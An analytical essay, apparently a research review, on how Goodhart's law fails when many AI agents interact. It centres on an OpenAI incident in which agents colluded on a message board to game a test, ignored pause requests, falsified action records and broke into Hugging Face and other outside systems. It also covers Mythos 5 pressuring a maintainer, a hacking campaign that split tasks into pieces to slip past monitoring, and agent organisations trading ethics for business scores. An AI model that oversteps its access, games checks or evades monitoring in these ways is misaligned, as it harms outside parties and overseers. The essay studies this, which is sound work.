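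The agents cooperated, but they also overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One said it would take a risky step unless somebody objected, then waited only about 40 seconds.

### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is exceptionally good evidence for a case of this kind. Most of what is known about Enron's schemes, for example, came from trading data and a few memos.

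The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and nearly all the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The researchers caught GPT-5.6 Sol making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. They did not catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out.

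OpenAI also limited the inquiry's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost everything they reviewed dated from that week. The inquiry did not cover the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern.

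OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the researchers say that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that, in some judgement calls, they considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again.

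The most serious gap in the evidence about what the group contributed concerns training. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of the training, and the company has an interest in how people understand what caused the behavior.

### What the group contributed

Agents certainly spread methods through the board. One agent suggested the general cheat, and another tested it and told the rest. After an agent confirmed a first way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is close to true by definition for the experiments on what happened after submission, since a lone agent has no other agents to report to.

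By 13 July the group had reached milestones but had not found the general way past the scorer that it was looking for. The researchers say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. As far as the test score is concerned, the board may even have helped OpenAI, because it spread the cheat along with a warning not to trust it. An agent that found the flag by itself and had never read the paper might have submitted it.

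Agents also treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the hesitant agent then treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

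This influence looks modest in the table of motives, where only 25 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment and 21 mentioned helping others. Those counts could understate it, since an agent that joined because all the others had might still write that it hoped to learn about the scorer.

Deference sometimes held agents back, too. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Some agents looked at what the board was doing and refused to take part. Between three and six agents in the whole set of records considered alerting a person, but none did.

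OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training. It trains its models to hand parts of a task to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. The company believes that agents carried this habit over to settings without the tool, where they occasionally improvised a channel, and that further training then reinforced it. Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI also considers subagent training an important reason why the agents deferred to one another. This explanation is plausible, because subagents need to follow instructions to be useful, but it remains a hypothesis until someone compares models trained with and without subagents.

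### What the agents would have done alone

Much of the misbehaviour began before the agents interacted as a group. Anderson, writing before the August reports, pointed out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and the later evidence supports him. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. The board seems to have attracted agents that were stuck and persistent, so the fact that over 90% of them joined the attack is weak evidence of what an average agent would have done.

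Single agents cheat without any encouragement. During training, one OpenAI agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. OpenAI says such behaviour became more common during the training that contributed to its research model. Even the general cheat for ExploitGym didn't require a group of agents, since OpenAI describes it as easy to work out from the test's public code.

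The agents also ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. The company had switched off filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full ability. Its systems for monitoring agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's products reduced agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

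Such a reduction may protect less well against a group that shares what it finds. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way out, at least one almost certainly will. Cutting each agent's chance to 0.01% still leaves a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and one may be enough if it can tell the others. Keeping agents from communicating would then matter as much as making each one better behaved.

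One agent alone could have made the score fail, but a group was necessary for some of the experiments and probably for an attack of this size. Nobody has run a single-agent baseline to show how much the group added. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, but they are a poor comparison because their tasks were generally easier. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI could still give GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks, with a permitted message board for half the agents and none for the rest. That would help, although Sol made up only 5% of the attackers and may respond differently from the research model when it can communicate with other agents.

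### Another developer's agents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a milder case on 4 August. Anderson recounts that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. During the same testing, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer.

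This makes it less likely that the behaviour is peculiar to OpenAI's models. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Anthropic may also train its models with subagents. The copies of Mythos 5 that fought over a shared directory were competing for a limited number of requests, whereas in the institute's tests one agent's leftover account could help the next without disadvantaging any agent in the group.

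Anderson thinks the two incidents show that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. He suggests that at OpenAI, contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group as a whole may have behaved worse than its members would have separately. He also warns that copies of a model may go wrong together in the same circumstances, even if none of them has a lasting harmful goal. The incident fits that warning, since nearly all the agents on OpenAI's board were copies of one model, but it isn't enough to tell whether shared weaknesses or persuasion caused the behavior.

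Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals has weaker support. He argues that an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, and so more likely to recruit. The agents at OpenAI did seek out other agents after getting stuck, but Anderson notes that their goal stayed small, since they were still trying to pass a test. One leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once the search turned up no link to the software it had to exploit. But 66 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour mentioned gaining infrastructure or credentials more broadly. Those could have been steps towards passing the test or towards a larger goal.

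### A test with real victims

OpenAI stresses that this was internal testing, in settings unlike those of its products, and that its own customers' data was unaffected. But the agents took private code and some internal data from Hugging Face, which was running a live service for other people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier, on 27 June, when a security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, but staff decided to let it continue.

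Only part of this case counts as real use. OpenAI relied on such scores to choose safeguards, and the damage was real. But the agents weren't serving any customer, and they lacked protections that a customer's agents would have had, so their behaviour is closer to a laboratory result. The incident is strong evidence that cooperating agents can harm outsiders while gaming a measure, but much weaker evidence about how often agents in ordinary products would try.

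## How well the five classes sort the cases

The agents that gamed OpenAI's test worked together, and Manheim's classes were not designed to cover cooperation. When he first posted the list on a forum, he said he hoped it was exhaustive and free of overlaps but wasn't sure it was either. He thought it might miss some failures among three or more parties, though he couldn't find any. In the published paper, he called the list "conceptually complete" but also described several things it leaves out.

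The five classes leave out failures that don't come from over-optimising a metric, such as a program that picks up a bias from its training data. They also leave out feedback loops in which a system's own output helps confirm its metric. Manheim's example is crime prediction. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police start by sending 60% of patrols to one of them. If patrols record crime in proportion to their numbers, that district will have 60% of recorded crime. A program that assigns next year's patrols by recorded crime will then keep the split at 60–40 indefinitely. A single program can create such a loop, although Manheim thinks these loops are especially hard to spot when several systems interact.

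Manheim excludes cases in which agents work together to manipulate a system, which is the most important omission here. His toy models also assume that agents optimise without explicit coordination or prior knowledge of each other.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Collusive pricing falls into this gap, because the sellers do well and the proxy that fails belongs to the competition authority. Manheim mentions collusion only in a closing remark about agents that pay others to behave in certain ways. He says the failures on his list can make collusion unprofitable, which would help buyers.

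Accidental steering can be stretched to cover the German petrol stations if the competition authority counts as the agent that didn't anticipate the result. But this would group them with the ten agents in the threshold model, who harm themselves and so might stop if they were warned. A warning wouldn't stop the petrol stations, because they would have a reason to carry on even if they understood what they were doing.

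The test-gaming case is closest to adversarial optimisation, since the agents were trying to pass by illegitimate means. However, an opponent in that class exploits its knowledge of the victim's metric, and these agents were mistaken about the metric. Some experimented with falsifying records of their actions, which is spoofing. Many wanted access to the scorer, which could have led to goal co-option. None of these classes describes what the agents gained by cooperating.

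Anderson calls the incident collusion, because the 700 or so attacking agents coordinated in a setting meant to keep them independent. A defender of the list could instead treat them as one opponent, which would make the case easier to classify but hide an important remedy, keeping the agents from communicating.

He also describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude to split the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other Claude agents, which may not have known what they were contributing to. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. How harmful each task looked was a poor proxy for how harmful the campaign was. Manheim's filtering class fits fairly well, since the hackers hid the overall purpose from the agents that did the work. The trick may not have needed several agents, though, because one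 agent with no memory of its earlier tasks might have worked as well.

The simplest way to fix the list is to add a sixth class for agents whose cooperation harms someone who relied on them to act independently. This class would cover both the petrol stations and the test.

### Cases that fit two classes

Manheim's own examples cross the boundaries between his classes. He lists overfishing under accidental steering but calls it a "type of coordination failure". Either label can be right, depending on what the fleets know. If no fleet knows how much fishing the population can bear, together they may steer it to collapse by accident. The failure is one of coordination when they all know the limit but keep fishing because one fleet's restraint would just leave more for the others.

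The model behind the employer and the recruitment agency also changed class, from goal co-option in the forum post to adversarial optimisation in the paper. The paper's choice is better because the agency never tampers with the employer's metric.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about Garrabrant's four mechanisms, criticised "adversarial" as too broad a category. It proposed dividing the category by how a person who delegates work gets the incentives wrong. The reward may be highest in the wrong place, or it may be highest in the right place but still push people the wrong way locally. Suppose a government taxes all of a person's income at 10% if they earn up to $50,000 and at 15% if they earn more. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while someone who earns $52,000 keeps only $44,200. A taxpayer who turns down the extra work hasn't deceived anyone or tampered with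 anything. Manheim's three adversarial classes concern what an opponent does to a victim, so they are of little use for classifying mistakes like this one, which the government made when it set the rules.

The post also suggested testing the four-part scheme by collecting many examples of Goodhart's law and trying to sort them. The same test makes sense for Manheim's five classes, and it would produce results like the overlaps above.

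### Is this just game theory?

A commenter on Manheim's online summary of his paper asked how the classes related to existing academic work. Accidental steering seemed new to the commenter. Coordination failure looked like a large prisoner's dilemma, and adversarial optimisation looked like a special case of the principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to a party with different interests. Spoofing and co-option looked like special cases of adversarial optimisation.

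In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. We can check whether the contention model fits this definition by letting its two agents, with funds of 10 each, bid either 1 or 2.

| First agent's bid | Second agent's bid | First agent's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
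| 2 | 1 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

If each agent wants to maximise its own output, it should bid 2 whatever the other does, so both finish with 4 when they could have had 4.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as the commenter said. But the agents in Manheim's model share the goal of raising total output, and a bid of 1 is always better for that. The dilemma arises only when each agent's metric is its own output, so a designer who chose that metric would create a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same goal. Game theory describes the dilemma well, but the Goodhart framing draws attention to the metric that caused it.

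The principal–agent objection is about half right. It fits the employer, who relies on an agency with its own interests, but not a trader who sets off a price move to exploit a rival's program, because the rival never delegated anything to the trader. In a comment beneath *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim agreed that many of the cases are principal–agent problems, but added that some are tragedies of the commons and others involve one agent directly corrupting another.

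In the last two classes, an opponent spoofs evidence or rewrites an objective. The motive is the same as that of an opponent who exploits a bad metric, so sorting by motive would put all three in one class. But they require different defenses. Keeping a metric secret hampers an opponent who needs to know it, auditing catches false evidence, and access controls keep intruders away from the objective. The three classes are therefore useful as a list of weak points to check, though a single attack can use more than one. Enron's Death Star, for example, belongs in two classes because the traders fed false schedules to CAISO's software, knowing how it would misread them.

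Manheim tried to preempt the comparison with game theory in his paper's summary. Game theory usually assumes that agents are rational, update their beliefs correctly, and know one another's objectives. He argued that real agents can't meet these conditions, because their models have to be much smaller than the world they describe. The exploitation in his paper becomes possible when agents don't know one another's objectives. Assuming that agents are uncertain about those objectives only postpones the difficulty, since someone still has to decide which objectives are possible.

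The commenter was not convinced, arguing that simplified assumptions can be good enough where the model is good, and that people would still overfish even if they knew exactly what would happen. Manheim replied that his classes had so many connections to other fields that tracing them would take another paper. The commenter thought that about 20 literature reviews would provide most of the benefit.

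The commenter has the stronger argument. The Q-learning sellers had no information about each other's objectives and were far from ideally rational, yet they learned to punish price cuts much as game theory describes. Manheim also concedes in the paper that game-theoretic notation could express the failures he describes, although it would need more complicated specifications. His argument about unrealistic assumptions is a good reason to distrust precise predictions about real agents, but it doesn't show that game theory can't describe his classes.

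### How the proxy broke and who broke it

In the same comment, Manheim wrote that all multi-agent failures "are actually single agent failure modes", caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. This seems to undercut his whole project. He also admitted that the paper had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped.

The remark makes sense if we separate how a proxy broke from what other agents did to break it. In the threshold model, the proxy broke at a total of 100, as it could have with a single agent, and the other agents pushed the total past that point. At Topock, Reliant acted directly on the price that others relied on, so the failure was causal and an opponent brought it about. In the petrol station case, the sellers' silent cooperation moved the market outside the conditions in which the authority's proxy worked, and the proxy broke.

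This is also the best defence of Manheim's claim to completeness. His four single-agent mechanisms may well cover every way a proxy can break, even though his five classes don't cover everything other agents can do to break it.

A second agent can make a measure worse by steering a victim towards options with noisier measurements, as in the example with ten options. This helps answer an old objection to the regressional variant. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argued that this variant isn't really Goodhart's law, because a noisy measure was imperfect from the start and selection doesn't make it any worse.

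The Goodhart framing is most useful when one event harms several parties. In the OpenAI incident, the measure at risk was OpenAI's test score. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, which was more harmful, but none of its own metrics had failed. OpenAI therefore needed both a better test and better containment, since a better test alone would have done little for Hugging Face.

### Sorting by whether cooperation is wanted

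*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures first by whether the agents ought to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should not, as in a market. When agents fail to cooperate but should, the failure is miscoordination if they have the same objective and conflict if their objectives only partly overlap. The paper has no category for agents with exactly opposed objectives, since one can gain only what the others lose.

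The definitions are stricter than the names suggest. Two agents that want the same prize don't have the same objective, because each wants a different winner. Conflict covers any outcome where agents with mixed motives could have made at least one of them better off without making another worse off, even if they never fought.

The case of the three agents that Anthropic told to rewrite one backend in different languages counts as a conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, which settles a question that Manheim's scheme left open. Even if each agent cared only about its own language, so that their goals were incompatible, a wrecked backend would have been worse than a finished one for the agent whose language was used, and better for none of them.

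An experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. One GPT-3.5 model was trained on American rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain by blocking the road, so this is a coordination failure rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each model's rule was a good proxy for clearing a path only when the other driver followed the same rule.

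Manheim's coordination class includes both miscoordination and conflict. The difference matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents communicate and reason better, while greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. But telling miscoordination from conflict requires knowing the agents' goals. The copies of Mythos 5 that fought over a shared directory were in conflict if each one's goal was to solve only its own maths problems, but had miscoordinated if they shared the goal of getting every problem solved.

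Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information that some agents have and others lack
- network effects, in which small changes to a network greatly alter how the group behaves
- selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- problems with commitment and trust
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack
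- security weaknesses specific to groups of agents

They don't claim the factors are exhaustive or mutually exclusive. Five of their 13 case studies have risk factors but no failure mode, because some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives. They describe Manheim's paper as the work most similar to theirs, but say over-optimisation doesn't neatly capture every factor. In one of their cases, for example, falsehoods spread through a network of AI models, which can happen without anyone optimising a metric.

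Their scheme has the opposite weakness. Calling the German petrol case collusion identifies what the sellers did, but not which measure the authority should stop trusting. They also designed the scheme largely with future systems in mind. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged when announcing the work that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged (*New Report*, 2025).

### Sorting by who is in charge

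Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the Australian government's industry department, which published it in August 2026. The report sorts deployments by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents, and any common standards are voluntary.

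They then list failures within each tier and identify who could prevent them. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have made the booking agent ask for the missing details. This is a failure between agents, but neither agent has over-optimised anything, so Manheim's list excludes it by design.

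A deployment can change tier without its owner noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may build an agent to deal with human customers and assume it controls the whole system. If a customer then sends their own agent, the system includes an agent the organisation doesn't govern.

The table sorts three cases under each scheme. Hammond and colleagues classified the first two themselves, and Anderson called the third collusion. The third case's risk factors and all the entries for the other two schemes are judgements based on the schemes' definitions.

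| Case | Manheim | Hammond and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash of May 2010 | Accidental steering, if interaction was necessary | No failure mode; network effects and destabilising dynamics | Closest to federated, since traders shared an exchange's rules |
| German petrol stations | No clear class | Collusion; selection pressures and emergent agency | Closest to open, since no shared rules governed the pricing programs |
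| OpenAI agents and the test | No clear class; elements of adversarial optimisation and spoofing | Collusion; emergent agency and multi-agent security | Singular as planned, open in practice |

The first two entries in the last column are only analogies, because Reid and colleagues limit their scheme to agents built on language models. The flash crash is the only one of the three cases that Manheim's list handles better than Hammond and colleagues' failure modes. Nobody needed a bad motive or a conflicting objective for trading volume to stop indicating how much selling the market could absorb.

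The OpenAI case is hard to classify under the Australian scheme. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a new tier by choosing to operate there, but OpenAI meant to run isolated agents under its sole control, and they reached other companies' systems anyway. Classifying the case by OpenAI's plan would assign every control to OpenAI and leave out Hugging Face, which had to defend itself against agents it didn't govern.

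## Whether more agents make proxy failure worse

Manheim thinks that adding agents makes proxy failure worse. He argues that every model of the world leaves something out, that other agents are harder to model than a world that doesn't respond, and that their optimisation changes the system the model describes.

### The amplification argument

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the first premise with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so she is smaller than it and can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. A second agent makes the environment even harder to model. If each agent held a complete working copy of the other along with anything else, each would have to be larger than the other, so at least one must rely on a simplified model of the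 other.

For the second premise, Manheim counts the possible situations in Texas Hold'em when nobody bets. With *P* players, each holding two private cards, and five shared cards on the table, the count is

52! / ((52 − 2*P* − 5)! × 2<sup>*P*</sup> × 5!)

This gives 2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> situations for two players. For three, he reports 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup>, but the correct count is 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The count is wrong because his printed formula has 2*P* where it should have 2<sup>*P*</sup> to ignore the order of each player's cards, and the two expressions are equal for two players but not for three. The error doesn't affect the argument, since a third player still multiplies the number of situations by 903, the number of ways to draw two cards from the remaining 43.

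Betting matters even more. Manheim cites an estimate of about 10<sup>18</sup> situations for a two-player game with limited betting, so the players' choices multiply the number of card situations by several hundred thousand. Adding two players who never bet would have a similar effect.

The third premise has some support from Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They studied players who learn by adapting to one another in games with randomly generated payoffs and many possible actions. As the number of players grows towards infinity, the range of conditions in which learning settles at a stable point shrinks to nothing. They suggest that chaos may be normal in such games. A player's model of the others' current behaviour would then keep going out of date.

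These premises make errors likely, but they don't establish that errors do more harm as more agents join. Poker is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Manheim notes that a program had already reached superhuman play in two-player no-limit poker, although it was far from solving the game. It only had to make smaller mistakes than its opponents.

Stable behavior can also be harmful. The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated settled on high prices. Profits were closer to the competitive level with four sellers than with two, so adding agents made that failure milder.

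A crowd can also be easier to predict than one of its members. If 10,000 shoppers each have an independent 10% chance of buying a product today, sales will usually be within about 60 of 1,000. But if all 10,000 use copies of one shopping agent that reach the same decision, sales will be either zero or 10,000. The second premise is therefore stronger when agents respond to one another or behave alike than when many agents act independently.

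### More contestants for one prize

The effect of the number of agents is simple to calculate when they compete for a score. Suppose each agent's score is its goal value plus noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the highest score wins.

| Contestants | Winner's average score | Winner's average goal value | Average goal value of the truly best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
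| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With more contestants, the winner's score overstates its goal value by more, with the gap growing from 1.09 to 2.29. The contestant with the highest goal value is also further ahead of the winner, so the organiser misses out on more. But the winner's goal value still rises, so an organiser who wants a good winner should invite all 1,000 contestants and expect the winning score to be too high.

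The score does become less useful for comparing the leaders. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 among all contestants, but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when the noise is normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly.

The main result is that the harm from selection depends on the shape of the noise, particularly its tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. The first case is a goal equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed noise. Once an exponentially distributed error exceeds some size, the expected excess is the same whatever that size is. If the average error is 0.25, any score above 1 implies an expected goal value of about 0.77. A score of 10 is no better a sign than a score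 of 2, so beyond that point tighter selection neither helps nor harms.

Heavier-tailed errors can reverse the gain. In a power law, the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only as a power of *x*, so very large errors keep occurring. Suppose half of all contestants are good and half are bad. A good contestant scores 1 plus an error, and a bad one scores only the error. Every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*².

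A contestant with a score just above 2 has an 89% chance of being good. At a score of 10 the chance is 58%, and at 100 it is 51%, because the one point that distinguishes a good contestant hardly matters beside an error of that size. The number of contestants then has this effect:

| Contestants | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 52% |

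Having a few contestants helps, but with a thousand, the contest is little better than choosing at random. It never becomes worse than random here, because the errors are independent of quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when the noise has a heavier tail than the goal, selecting fewer than the top 14% by a metric may be counterproductive, even if the metric has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are rough guides, and applying them requires some knowledge of how often huge errors occur, which may not be available from ordinary data.

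### When the worst contestants make the largest errors

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. When the distributions are normal, selecting more tightly on the proxy keeps raising the expected value of the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero. They call this a "benign" Goodhart effect.

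The result requires the goal to vary more than the error. This guarantees that the goal's variance plus its covariance with the error is positive, which is necessary for the expected goal to rise with the score. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, that sum is −0.5. The expected goal then falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, even without a heavy tail.

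In their other case, the error has a heavy tail and contestants with a low goal value tend to have the largest errors. With one choice of settings, the average goal value is 1, but among contestants that score above 20 it is about 1/400, almost the lowest available. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" for this outcome, in which the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used the word more broadly, for any case in which further selection harms the goal.

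The calculations so far also apply to a single agent. A writer who produces 1,000 drafts and submits the one with the highest score creates the same problem as 1,000 writers with one draft each. The amount of selection matters, and adding agents is one way to increase it. Interaction matters when agents change their behaviour in response to rivals, for example by choosing how large their own errors are likely to be.

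Economists have studied this question by looking at risk-taking. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, analysed contests in which people choose how much risk to take instead of how hard to work, and concluded that fewer contestants may lead to better selection. Fang and Noe (2022), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, reached a similar conclusion about promotions. When many people compete for a few places, they adopt riskier strategies, so their performance is a weaker indicator of their ability.

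Suppose one able contestant always scores 1. Each weaker rival can either score 0 safely or take a gamble with a 10% chance of scoring 2. Playing safe always loses, so the rivals gamble. The able contestant wins 90% of the time against one rival, but only 12% of the time against 20. With that many rivals, the able contestant would have a reason to gamble too, if it could. Limiting the number of contestants helps the score identify the able one here, but would have been a mistake in the contest with normal noise.

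### Four agents and one hidden answer

Experiments with a single-agent baseline show what happens to particular models, beyond what calculations show could happen. Anthropic ran one such experiment in its 2026 study of groups of Claude agents. Four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but some agents held private facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the right one.

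If all four agents know three facts that favour option A, and each also knows a different private fact that favours option B, each starts out preferring A by three facts to one. They can discover that B is ahead by four to three only by pooling what they know.

Groups of Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority in about 85% of the 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, four agents voting by coin toss would have given the right option a majority 31% of the time, so most models gained little or nothing from the discussion.

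The agents' apparent consensus was a poor proxy for the truth because they agreed for the same incomplete reasons. However, the cause remains partly open, because the baseline compares a group whose members each hold some of the facts with one agent that holds them all. An organisation that could give one agent all the facts should probably do so, but the result doesn't mean that four agents with all the facts would do worse than one.

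Similarity between agents makes such false agreement more likely. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch of code. In another, agents could create anything impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Agents that wrote fiction without any guidance on the subject repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

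None of these coincidences did much harm. They matter because people usually treat agreement among several advisers as stronger evidence than one opinion. If the advisers are near-copies, their agreement may be almost no stronger as evidence than a single adviser's opinion.

Anthropic's search for software flaws is evidence on the other side. In code searched both by a group of agents and by agents working separately, the group did no worse per token. Only 12 of the 266 flaws the group found had also turned up in the separate agents' search. The group's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

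The task also made the proxy harder to inflate, because agents reviewed each other's findings and a separate arbiter decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. That check makes the task very different from a hiring decision that depends on whom the agents believe. Performance also depended on the model, since an Opus 4.8 group found only 41 flaws.

### Organisations that pursue business goals harder

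Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team mainly at the same company, made the most direct comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an organisation of agents built on the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with the model developer's published ethical standards. The business score is therefore a proxy for what a responsible client would want.

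In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write proposals in scenarios inspired by cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In another, a software team had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false articles tended to attract more. In the last, the team had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

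With Opus 4.1, organisations had better business results but worse ethics scores than single agents in all three settings. Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the newer Opus 4.5. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
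| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused the consultancy tasks more often than organisations did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But with Opus 4.1, refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap between single agents and organisations. Human raters, who judged 74 of the proposals without using the model's scores, also rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

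The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work, so an agent that prepared financial projections never considered the whole proposal, and ethical limits were lost when nobody wrote them into its assignment. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored these agents and then stopped including them in the discussion, so the final proposal came from the agents most willing to write it.

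In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm, yet it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues report that simple review-based interventions failed to close the gap.

These mechanisms depend on having several agents, but the size of the gap may also reflect effort. An organisation can explore more solutions than one agent, and a single agent that worked harder on the business goal might also have behaved less ethically. Shen and colleagues gave single coding agents extra iterations and told single consultants to simulate a discussion between specialists, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. A cleaner test would compare the ethics scores of organisations and single agents at the same level of business success.

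The effect also did not appear with every model. The organisations built on GPT-4.1 did not show a similar gap, partly because its single agents already had low ethics scores. With GPT-5-mini, the single agents were more effective than the organisations, whose members struggled to send emails in the right format. Across 90 designs with 3 to 16 agents, the results did not depend strongly on how the organisation was built. The study therefore supports the claim that moving from one agent to several makes things worse with some models. It gives much less support to the claim that each additional agent does so.

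### Two agents and an off switch

Developers mostly test models one at a time, in effect using the results as a proxy for how a group of them will behave. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines when that proxy fails for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people stop or change it.

In the model, an agent that is unsure how valuable its action would be to a person can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or veto the action. Waiting guards against harmful actions, but the person sometimes makes the wrong decision. If the agent's belief about the value is normal with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how erratic the person's decisions are, the agent waits when *μ* is between −*σ*²/(2*β*) and *σ*²/(2*β*). With *σ* and *β* both 1, the agent waits if it expects a value of 0.4 and acts if it expects 0.6.

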